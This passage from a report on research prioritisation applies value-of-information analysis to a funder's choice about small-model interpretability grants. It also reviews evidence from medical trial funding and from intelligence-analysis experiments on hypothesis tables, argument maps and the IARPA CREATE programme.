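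Other funders' spending matters for the same reason. Suppose another funder already spends the same amount on small models. Under the square-root rule, doubling the total raises the benefit by only 41%, so after the first letter the funder's money would add 19.7 units instead of 47.6. The alternative would be better even if H were certain. If the other funder then reads both letters and withdraws, the funder's own grants will be worth 43.4 units, more than before, even though H is now less probable. A direction can end up short of money if the same argument persuades every funder to leave, so the funder should ask who else has received the letters.

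### Switching costs

Suppose closing the existing projects and starting new ones would lose the equivalent of 3 units. The alternative is then worth 42 to a funder who already supports small models, who should switch only if H falls below 27.5%. A funder already committed to the alternative should switch to small models only if H is above 35%. After both letters H is at 29.25%, so the funder who already supports small models should stay, while a new funder should choose the alternative, even if the two agree on every estimate.

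Only future costs count. Money already spent on small models is gone whichever option the funder chooses.

Start-up costs create a similar problem in medicine. Glynn (2019), in *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, considers giving patients with brain injuries early treatment to prevent blood clots. On the higher of two assumptions about cost, the health gains take 14 years to repay the initial outlay. A trial would produce results in about five years, so a health service that adopted the treatment immediately could learn, long before recovering the outlay, that the treatment doesn't work. If the funder expects more evidence about H, it has a similar reason to delay any change that would be expensive to reverse.

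### Why the leading option is probably overrated

The funder presumably chose small-model research because it scored highest among several options, which is a reason to distrust the score. Suppose ten directions are each worth 45 units, and the funder's estimates have random errors of about 5 units. The highest of the ten estimates will then average nearly 53. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It happens even when no single estimate is biased, because the option with the top score is likely to be one the funder overestimated.

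The remedy is to move every estimate towards the average for comparable directions, moving less reliable estimates further. If the true values vary about as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway. With an average of 40, the original 52 becomes 46 and the alternative's 45 becomes 42.5, so the order stays the same.

The order can change if one estimate is much rougher than the other. Suppose the typical error is 10 units for small-model research and 2.5 for the alternative, while true values still vary by about 5. Then the estimate for small-model research falls from 52 to 42.4 and the estimate for the alternative falls from 45 to 44, so the alternative was ahead before any letter arrived. Rankings based on a few opinions, like those in the 2025 survey of AI research areas, are especially vulnerable to this kind of reversal.

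### Finding out before choosing

After the first letter, the funder could pay someone to find out whether P1 is true. If it is, H falls to 27.5%, small-model research is worth 42, and the funder takes the alternative for 45. If it isn't, H rises to 45% and small-model research is worth 56. The funder can therefore expect

0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 56 = 49.4

units, compared with 47.6 from choosing immediately. The answer is worth 1.8 units, so the funder should pay for it if it costs less than that.

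This gain is the *value of information*. In general, it is the average value of the best choice after each possible answer, minus the value of the best choice now. Glynn, Gc and colleagues distinguish several versions in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*. The *expected value of perfect information* is the gain from removing all the uncertainty that bears on the choice, which here means learning whether H is true. The gain from learning only P1 is the expected value of *partial* perfect information. The *expected value of sample information* is the gain from a particular study, which reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

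| What the funder learns | Worth after the first letter | Worth after both letters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether H is true | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| Whether P1 is true | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Whether P2 is true | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| The laboratory's comparison of the two kinds of model | 0 | 1.4 |

After the first letter, the comparison is worth nothing because either result would leave the probability of H above the tie point, at 31.9% or 39.2%, and the funder would keep the grants. Question informativeness still gives the comparison a positive score because it counts any change in belief. After the second letter, the comparison becomes worth having because a result in favour of H would raise its probability from 29.25% to 36.25% and save the grants. A more accurate study, one that gave the right answer about P1 nine times in ten, would already be worth 1.2 units after the first letter.

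The second letter also changes which premise to check. The value of checking P1 more than doubles because both arguments depend on it. The value of checking P2 falls by more than half because refuting it would no longer remove the whole case against H.

Perfect information about H was worth 15 units before the first letter and 16.4 after it, because the letter brought the two options closer to a tie, where information is most valuable. So an argument too weak to change the grants can still be a good reason to pay for a check.

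Delay can easily cancel the gain. If waiting for the answer about P1 made the funder's eventual choice worth 4% less, its expected value would fall from 49.4 units to 47.4, slightly below that of choosing immediately. Learning whether H is true is worth far more, but it may take three years.

### A trial of shoulder rehabilitation

Health researchers have developed these calculations furthest. Glynn and colleagues apply them to a proposed British trial for people recovering from surgery on torn shoulder tendons. Patients normally keep their arm in a sling for four weeks, and the trial would compare this with letting them remove the sling when they feel able. The calculation takes four steps.

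1. **Describe the uncertainty.** In a small pilot study, early movement improved scores on a 100-point scale of pain and disability by 5.5 points. The 95% interval ran from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse, which implies a 22% chance that early movement is actually harmful.
2. **Estimate the cost of a wrong choice.** On current evidence, doctors should choose early movement. Averaged over the chance that this is wrong, the expected loss is a little under one point per patient. With 9,000 operations a year, it comes to 8,584 points annually.
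3. **Add up the years.** If the answer stays useful for 20 years, the total is 123,467 points after discounting future benefits. The trial would take 4.5 years to report, which reduces this to 87,727.
4. **Compare with the cost.** The trial would cost about £1.8 million, or £21 per point. That is roughly £4,500 for each *quality-adjusted life year*, equivalent to one year of life in full health.

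Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, give £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year as the usual British limit for a treatment. By that standard the trial looks like excellent value, but Glynn and colleagues' figure is a best case, because it assumes that the trial removes all the uncertainty about the primary outcome and that doctors act on the result. The 20 years is also an assumption.

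The application included this analysis and won funding. That shows that applicants can do the calculation, but not that it influenced the decision.

### Two British pilots

The first British funding panels to try the method were not especially impressed. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (2004), Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues prepared estimates for the National Health Service's Health Technology Assessment programme, which commissions research on treatments and tests. They modelled four topics, including long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections and screening for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease.

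The antibiotics model gave details that a panel would not have learned by simply rating "antibiotics for urinary infections" as important. Perfect information was worth £4.6 million across eight groups of children, and almost half of this came from three-year-old girls without reflux, a backflow of urine towards the kidneys. For some groups, particularly three-year-old boys, more research might not have been worth its cost. The model also indicated that a new trial should follow children for longer than six months.

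Two panels considered the other topics, and 21 members gave feedback. Nine said the model had contributed "not at all" to their decision, the lowest score, and only three rated its contribution 4 or 5 out of 5. Eight gave a 4 or 5 for how helpful such models could be in the future.

One panel did change its decision. The programme's senior lecturers thought the model had contributed, but they also thought the panel might simply have re-examined the research question more carefully. Six of the panel's ten members had said the model contributed nothing.

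A second pilot, for the institute that advises the health service on which treatments to use, found very large differences between topics. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005) put the value of perfect information at £2.8 million for a method of cervical screening and £865 million for drugs to prevent further strokes. Even a rough calculation can distinguish values that differ three-hundredfold. The funder's two options differ by only a few units, so the funder would need much more accurate inputs to gain as much from the method.

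### Nine cancer trials

The most informative test took place at SWOG, an American network of cancer researchers funded by the National Cancer Institute. SWOG's executive committee scores proposed trials and decides which to send to the institute for possible funding. A full model would have taken too long, so Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues developed a process fast enough to inform the committee's decisions in "real time" (*Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses*, 2016). According to *Structured Approach to Prioritizing Cancer Research Using Stakeholders and Value of Information* (Ramsey, 2025), the team built it using nine randomly selected proposals that the committee had reviewed between 2008 and 2013.

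The process uses a deliberately simple model in which patients can be in at most three states: alive before the trial's main endpoint, alive after it, or dead. Analysts take most of the numbers from the proposal, simulate the trial's possible results, and compare the treatment decisions that would follow with those doctors would make on existing evidence.

In 2015 and 2016, the committee used these estimates for nine new proposals (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018, *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*). Members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) before and after seeing its estimate.

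| Cancer | Average score before | Average score after | Estimated value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 2.22 | 2.50 | −$1.1 billion |
| Gastric | 2.50 | 3.40 | −$1.1 billion |
| Pancreatic | 2.50 | 2.83 | $0.73 billion |
| Breast | 2.50 | 2.56 | −$0.067 billion |
| Breast | 2.75 | 2.88 | $2.4 billion |
| Bladder | 2.75 | 2.50 | $2.4 billion |
| Breast | 2.88 | 3.38 | −$0.033 billion |
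| Colorectal | 3.00 | 4.00 | −$2.1 billion |
| Unknown origin | 4.00 | 4.00 | $16.4 billion |

The average score changed for eight of the nine proposals and got worse for seven of them. Six scores moved in the direction of the estimate and two moved against it. The trial with by far the highest estimated value started with the worst score, which didn't change. Carlson and colleagues found no significant association between the estimates and the changes in score.

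They do report a statistically significant difference between the rankings before and after (p = 0.03), but the test they used compares pairs of scores, and a general drop in scores would produce the same result. The order also changed, with the bladder trial rising from joint fifth to joint first and the gastric trial falling from joint second to seventh. That could matter to a funder with money for only three trials, but it made no difference at SWOG, because no proposal moved between "approve" and "reject".

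The study can't show that the estimates caused even these movements. It had no comparison group of proposals that the committee scored twice without seeing an estimate, and people often become more critical on a second look. The committee voted anonymously, so Carlson and colleagues also couldn't track individual members' votes.

### Whether reviewers chose better

Reviewers can change their scores without improving them. Checking whether the SWOG committee's second scores were better would require comparing both sets with what the trials eventually achieved. This is hard, as is testing experts on the value of research, because the benefits appear slowly and are difficult to trace to one project. Andronis (2015), in *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*, adds that even a correct prediction could be luck, since it depends on assumptions about future patients and treatments.

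Another obstacle is that rejected trials produce no results. A funder could partly avoid this by giving reviewers estimates for a random half of the proposals and later checking which half led to more changes in treatment, but it would need far more than nine proposals.

Andronis argues that validation may not be essential, because governments already rely on cost-effectiveness studies that researchers rarely validate. This is a reasonable defence of the logic, since choosing the option with the higher expected value is better on average if the inputs are right. But it doesn't help with inputs that may be badly wrong. The SWOG experts struggled to say how uncertain they were about the treatments, so the team had to survey whole disease committees or use historical success rates instead. Someone allocating money to AI interpretability has no comparable record of past successes to use.

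### Why funders rarely use the method

Time is the most obvious barrier. Each topic in the first British pilot took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. The programme prepared summaries of about 45 topics a year, so modelling one year's topics would have taken one person more than five years. Both British teams also reported a shortage of trained analysts.

Faster methods have reduced this problem, but the practice has not become common. Minelli and Baio wrote in 2015 that there were "no real barriers to wider uptake" in research prioritisation. Five years later, Fleurence and Selby wrote in *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?* that research funders still did not routinely use quantitative methods. Carlson and colleagues think the remaining barriers are mainly cultural.

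Some of the objections are about what to value, and more training won't remove them. SWOG researchers complained that their trials were valued lower because of drug prices they couldn't control. The team added a version that left out treatment costs, and in it every trial had a positive value. Researchers on rare cancers objected that a trial affecting few patients would always look poor, so the team also reported the value per patient. Both changes made the results more acceptable, but a committee with several numbers for each trial still has to decide which to use.

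At the end of the study, 42% of the committee members who answered the survey supported adding the estimates to their reviews, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. A few members declined to take part in the training or scoring, so support across the whole committee may have been lower.

Andronis asks who should do the analysis. Applicants know the subject, but they want the funding, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the uncertainty and make their research look more valuable. Independent analysts would avoid this conflict of interest, but the funder would have to pay them. Andronis suggests doing the analysis only for proposals that reach the final stages or are especially expensive.

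The largest barrier for the interpretability funder is that these methods were designed for research like medical trials, which usually compare two existing treatments. Analysts can count the patients who will need one or the other, but nobody can count the future decisions that depend on whether small-model methods carry over. The funder can still do the calculation with 100, 20 and 45 in minutes, and try other values to see whether the choice changes. A longer calculation is unlikely to make those three guesses much better.

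### Uptake since 2024

Recent work shows more interest from researchers than from their funders. Glynn and colleagues report that organisations that set research priorities still typically rely on narrative judgement, without numbers. Their online calculator needs only nine pieces of information, most of which applicants already provide. In Australia, *A pilot study to prospectively estimate the health and economic return* (Tuffaha, 2022) had already tried a similar analysis on a single grant application.

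*Do Funders, Regulators, and Ethics Bodies Support Informative Trials?* reviews the guidance that funders and other bodies give to people planning trials. Funders ask applicants to justify the need for a trial and suggest evidence such as published literature, preliminary data and knowledge of biological mechanisms. An applicant can supply all of this without estimating how valuable the trial's result would be.

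*Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and Chick, 2025) discusses trials that use value-of-information estimates to change course while they are running. In 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* added value of information to the criteria for deciding whether to keep testing ways of running trials, such as methods of recruiting patients. The evidence was so sparse that researchers using the five existing criteria were unlikely ever to conclude that they should stop. The same could happen to the interpretability funder, who will always be able to find another uncertain premise to check. Comparing the value of each answer with its cost gives the funder a reason to stop checking and make the grant.

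## How hypothesis tables performed in tests with intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts have a job much like the funder's. They have to tell somebody how likely a claim is, based on incomplete and sometimes one-sided arguments. Their agencies have spent two decades training them in step-by-step methods, so researchers can compare analysts who use a method with analysts who don't. Much of that research concerns Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the table that Johansson suggests for comparing hypotheses before mapping an argument.

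### Why agencies adopted the techniques

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed ACH when structured analytic techniques were largely optional. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which people blamed partly on intelligence failures. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes how official reviews led to reforms meant to remove bias from analysts' judgement. A 2004 US law required agencies to use the techniques, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

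Heuer was especially concerned about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out or overweight evidence that supports an existing belief. A table that makes analysts compare every piece of evidence with every hypothesis seems an obvious remedy, and the agencies largely assumed it worked. The US government's 2009 manual calls ACH "a highly effective technique" when there is a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence for this, as Mandel and colleagues point out.

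### How the table works

The analyst lists mutually exclusive hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, then adds up the negative ratings in each column and ignores the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least negative total ranks as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on a few key items and lists future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

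Suppose a town's water main has failed, and an engineer fills in this invented table:

| Evidence | Burst pipe | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The main is 80 years old | +2 | 0 |
| Two similar mains burst this winter | +2 | 0 |
| The ground above the main is waterlogged | +2 | +1 |
| Nobody has claimed responsibility | +2 | −1 |
| Inspectors passed the main last month | −2 | 0 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

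Sabotage has the less negative total, so it ranks first.

### Where the count departs from Bayes' rule

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule of ignoring supporting evidence comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. His argument applies to universal claims, whereas "the pipe burst" is a claim about one event. A single piece of contrary evidence rarely refutes such a claim. For example, an inspection that finds no crack doesn't rule out a burst, because inspectors can miss cracks.

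Bayes' rule uses all five rows. Suppose each of the first four facts is twice as probable after a burst as after sabotage, the inspection result is only a quarter as probable, and the facts are independent. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2⁴ × ¼, or 4, in favour of a burst pipe. Burst pipes are also far more common than sabotage. If they cause fifty failures for every one caused by sabotage, the odds in favour of a burst pipe are 200 to 1.

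ACH doesn't account for how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence was considered. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) raises this as an objection, because methods based on probability theory require such a prior for each hypothesis. Leaving out priors matters little if the hypotheses start out about equally likely, but it can reverse their ranking if they don't.

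The ratings are also too coarse. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. They differ only in how strong a conflict must be to be rated −2. All three give A a total of −5, but their totals for B are −6, −5 and −3. So the first analyst ranks A higher, the second has a tie, and the third ranks B higher.

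### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half the analysts to use ACH after a half-day of training. The other half worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

Each analyst read about a captive from an invented region with four tribes. The materials gave each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of its members with each of 12 traits, such as being under 40 or practising a religion. The analysts learned which traits the captive had and estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the correct answers if the traits are independent within each tribe.

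The table below compares those answers with two mistaken approaches. The ACH totals subtract 1 for each trait that fewer than half of a tribe share with the captive, or 2 if only 10% share it.

| Tribe | Share of population | ACH total | Probability if population shares are ignored | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | −7 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | −7 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | −7 | 33% | 46% |
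| Dengo | 45% | −9 | 15% | 31% |

Three tribes tie for first in the ACH totals, and Dengo, actually the second most likely tribe, comes last. Other cut-offs would give other totals, but more precise scoring wouldn't solve the problem, because an analyst who handled all 12 traits perfectly but ignored the population shares would choose Acanda, the least likely of the four.

The ACH group did slightly worse than the group without ACH. Its probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without. Differences this large would occur by chance about one time in seven or eight, so the experiment is only weak evidence that ACH does harm. There was no sign that ACH helped, even with ranking the tribes, which is what it is meant for.

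ACH did make analysts much better at one skill, judging which traits were informative. ACH users' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the ACH users who judged this well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who judged it badly. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH directs attention to each piece of evidence in turn and then gives analysts a poor rule for combining the pieces.

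### What the analysts wrote down

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the same 50 analysts' written notes to see how they reached their answers. It uses the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a separate test.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
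| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some rows leave out analysts whose notes were unclear. The most worrying result is in the first row, where about half of the untrained analysts used the population shares, while nearly all of those following ACH left them out. ACH allows analysts to use such information, but people who are busy following a procedure may well overlook information that isn't part of its steps.

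Most of the trained analysts also ignored the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence and added up the evidence on both sides, so the experiment didn't test ACH as Heuer designed it. But the totals above suggest that the method would still have failed on this task if analysts had followed the instruction more strictly.

### Evidence of doubtful quality

Analysts rarely get exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, a task with vaguer evidence. In six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with reliability ratings.

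The cases had no correct answer, so the researchers checked whether participants' answers were consistent with their own interpretation of the labels. Before the cases, each participant said what probability they attached to each label. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and expects a poorly rated informant to be right 55% of the time and a top-rated one 95%. The background check and the poorly rated informant point to a street artist, and the top-rated informant points to a gang member. The odds on a street artist are then 75/25 × 55/45 × 5/95, or about 0.19, so this person should give a gang member a probability of about 84%.

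Participants who used ACH gave answers no closer to those implied by their own judgments than participants who didn't. When the researchers presented the same case with the two hypotheses swapped, answers that should have matched differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a borderline statistically significant difference. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A statement they considered equally likely to be true or false still had about a third of the effect of a certainly true one.

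Both groups adjusted their probabilities much less than Bayes' rule implied, as people did in the older experiments with coloured chips. The answers it implied were on average 33 percentage points from 50%, while the participants' actual answers, rescaled to add up to 100%, were only 13 points from it. Part of that gap may come from careless answers about the labels, since nearly a third of participants gave at least one label a probability of 0% or 100%. The participants were members of the public who had seen a one-page introduction to ACH, so the results are weaker evidence about trained analysts than the experiment's size suggests.

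Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent after they used it, and averages of their answers were less accurate. They tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The funder would make the same mistake if it counted both critics' letters in full when the letters share P1.

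### Whether the table reduces confirmation bias

ACH might still reduce confirmation bias, which was Heuer's main aim. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported the first experiment to test this directly, from MITRE, an American research organisation. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the experiment in a journal under the same title. The 24 participants, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, studied the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches, said after each batch how confident they were in three possible causes, and rated how far each piece supported each cause.

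Cheikes and colleagues measured the bias as the correlation between people's confidence in a cause and their ratings of the next batch of evidence for it. A correlation of zero would mean that prior beliefs made no difference.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

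ACH greatly reduced the bias among people without experience. It made no significant difference to the experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The groups were tiny. The ACH users also rated each piece of evidence as they read it, while the others rated it all at the end, so timing could explain some of the difference. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment can't show who was right.

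Later studies were no more favourable. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people receive evidence. In a 2020 experiment by Maegherman and colleagues, 191 law students investigated a suspect who appeared guilty. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias looked for evidence of innocence equally readily. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

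The newest of these experiments, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), tested the table's layout. Each of the 161 participants, who were university students and staff, got the same evidence as a table with the hypotheses across the top (as in ACH), a table with the hypotheses down the side, or plain text. In one task, people who counted only supporting evidence would choose the first hypothesis, and people who considered the contrary evidence would choose the second. Most people given the ACH layout or the text chose the first, while most people given the table with the hypotheses down the side chose the second.

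The researchers suggest that reading along a row lets people finish with one hypothesis before starting the next. Swapping a table's rows and columns takes no extra work, so the idea is worth trying, but the result comes from a single task with two hypotheses.

In a second study, Dhami and colleagues gave the ACH layout to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did, though that group had just nine people. If analysts rarely rely on supporting evidence alone, ACH has little of that bias to remove.

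### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the British analysts' answers afterwards instead of changing how they worked. The first correction makes the probabilities add up to 100%. If an analyst gives four hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the researchers subtract 5 points from each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total is simpler and reduced the error to 13 points.

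The second correction is to average several people's answers. Averaging all 50 analysts' answers after the first correction brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Most of the benefit came from the first three people.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Even after the first correction, the typical analyst did worse than someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25%, which would have been wrong by about 13 points. Averaging pulls answers towards the middle, and Mandel and colleagues found that it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it couldn't do for random answers, so the analysts evidently knew something that was hard to see in any one person's figures.

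Other research supports correcting and combining forecasts of real events. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and that moving them closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies produced substantially more accurate forecasts than ordinary analysis did on the same questions. Training also helped in an earlier study by Mandel, where a short course in Bayesian reasoning raised the share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable from 53% to 83%.

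### How often analysts use the techniques

Analysts use the techniques much less than the official enthusiasm suggests. The dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and a third said they never used them. Analysts who had training or thought the techniques valuable used them more. Time pressure made no significant difference, although RAND, a research organisation, heard complaints about lack of time in nearly all its interviews.

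RAND's researchers also looked for the techniques in finished intelligence reports. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, read 63 papers from 2013 and 2014:

| Papers | Number read | Showed use of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics | 20 | 8 |

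Many of the 18 used alternative scenarios, and none visibly used ACH. Analysts may have used ACH without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all of those described their research methods.

Artner and colleagues judged that papers using the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than papers that didn't, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. A wider range is useful to a government preparing for surprises, but the finding is close to true by definition, because writing "alternative scenarios" means considering several outcomes. They knew which papers used a technique, and they didn't check whether any of the forecasts came true. They present the review as a pilot for a larger study and draw no firm conclusions from it.

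### The case for the defence

Supporters say the tables were meant to do more than improve accuracy. A table shows colleagues and readers how an analyst reached a conclusion, helps a team find exactly where its members disagree, and may prompt someone to think of an explanation that everybody had missed. Artner and colleagues compare the analyst's role in this view to that of a football scout, who is there to help the coach beat the other team, not to predict the score.

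The experiments partly undercut the claim that the tables make analysts' reasoning transparent. Nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, so a reader who trusted the table would have misunderstood their reasoning. The untrained analysts' conclusions matched their working in every case that Dhami, Belton and Mandel could check. A table can still have the more modest benefit of recording what evidence an analyst considered.

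There is much less evidence about teamwork and insight. In one study, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH and all still showed confirmation bias, but the study had no comparison group without ACH. In another, with 27 junior engineers, those who used ACH did not consistently think of more hypotheses than those who used one of two other techniques. The larger experiments couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses, because they gave participants the hypotheses. A method that helps people notice a missing hypothesis could be valuable even if it combines the evidence poorly.

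Supporters also object that invented tribes are nothing like real intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This is a fair point about combining evidence, but analysts working on real problems must also identify the hypotheses and evidence, and ACH might help more with that.

One review of earlier research, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is more favourable and finds moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But it also concludes that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which goes against ACH's central rule. Mandel and colleagues consider the older studies too small and too poorly controlled to justify such confidence. Mandel or Dhami took part in most of the unfavourable experiments since 2018, so more tests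 by other researchers would be useful, though Whitesmith's result and the MITRE result for experienced analysts were also unfavourable.

### Scoring the critic's letter

None of these experiments asked anyone to judge a single argument, so the case against using ACH for the critic's letter rests mainly on arithmetic. Suppose the funder makes a table with two columns, "the methods carry over" and "the methods fail". The first letter is inconsistent with "carry over" and consistent with "fail", so the columns total −1 and 0, and "fail" ranks first. "Fail" would rank first even if the funder had started 90% confident in H, although a likelihood ratio of 0.75 lowers 90% only to 87%. The second letter would add another −1 to the "carry over" column, whether or not it shared a premise with the first letter.

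The useful part of ACH is a question that Britain's official handbook tells analysts to ask of each hypothesis, "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would the evidence be?" The evidence route uses exactly these probabilities. But as Dhami, Belton and Mandel point out, the handbook then has analysts turn them into scores from 0 to 4 and add the scores up. The funder should instead keep the probabilities, put each hypothesis's prior in the first row of the table, and multiply the prior by the probabilities for that hypothesis.

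The funder can also use the corrections that improved the British analysts' estimates. Suppose a colleague gives the methods a 50% chance of carrying over and, when asked separately, a 70% chance of failing. These add up to 120%, so dividing 50% by 120% gives a corrected 42% chance that the methods carry over. Doing this with three colleagues and averaging the results takes less time than filling in an ACH table.

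## How argument maps and Bayesian networks performed in tests for intelligence work

Hypothesis tables did badly in experiments partly because adding up scores is a poor way to combine evidence. Ordinary argument maps and Bayesian networks don't rely on such scores, so they might do better. Researchers have tested both on problems like those analysts face, mostly for a US government programme that ran from 2017 to 2020.

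### Diagrams of two flawed articles

MITRE, which ran the experiment on the battleship explosion, also tested Toulmin's scheme for diagramming arguments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment with 22 employees of a research company with an interest in intelligence analysis, about half of whom had worked as analysts. Twelve read an article arguing that better health care in the US can also be cheaper, and ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. The researchers had edited both articles to look reasonable but contain serious gaps, such as having no answers to objections.

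Participants rated the soundness of the argument on a five-point scale. They then spent about 24 minutes on a tutorial and 44 minutes making a Toulmin diagram of the article, and rated the argument again. Because the articles were flawed, a lower second rating counted as an improvement. The average rating fell by 0.6 points for the health care article and rose by 0.2 for the Saudi one, which could easily be chance.

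Even the fall of 0.6 is only just statistically significant, on a test that looked only for changes in the expected direction. The experiment also had no control group, so people may have become more critical because they spent another hour thinking about the article. The researchers had written the Saudi article to fit Toulmin's scheme, and they suggest that diagrams may help more with badly organised arguments. That would favour mapping the critic's letter, but the suggestion is based on a difference between two articles.

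The ten people who mapped the Saudi article produced very different diagrams. Each listed between 1 and 22 supporting facts and between 0 and 9 rebuttals, although the article contained no rebuttals. The shortest diagram had 98 words and the longest had 1,205.

Participants next saw somebody else's diagram of the article they hadn't read, rated the argument, and then read the article. With the Saudi article, the ratings hardly changed. With the health care article, people rated the argument 1.2 points lower when they had only the diagram. Cheikes and colleagues attribute this to confusing diagrams, because the people who found the diagrams hardest to understand changed their ratings the most. But the diagrams may have exposed real weaknesses that the article's prose hid. A funder who sends a colleague a map of the critic's argument should therefore send the letter too.

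### The CREATE programme

In January 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a much larger effort called CREATE, short for Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation. It paid four university teams to build or test systems that would help groups reason better. Boicu, Marcu and colleagues (2018), in *Co-Arg*, describe them:

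| University | System | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| George Mason | Co-Arg | A team brainstorms, then each member builds a formal argument |
| Monash | BARD | A small group builds a Bayesian network |
| Syracuse | TRACE | Researchers test existing structured techniques to find the best |
| Melbourne | SWARM | A large group writes and improves reports online |

IARPA wanted each system to improve the quality of reasoning by at least 0.25 standard deviations in the programme's first phase and 1.0 in its third, according to *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020). The forecasting company Good Judgment and a Johns Hopkins laboratory were to compare the four systems with Google Docs. They gave volunteers a series of problems and let them choose a system for each.

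IARPA stopped the comparison early, without any statistically useful data, because so many volunteers dropped out, whichever system they were using. IARPA paid them little or nothing, and some systems needed hours of training. Korb and colleagues report that people dropped out during training roughly in proportion to its length.

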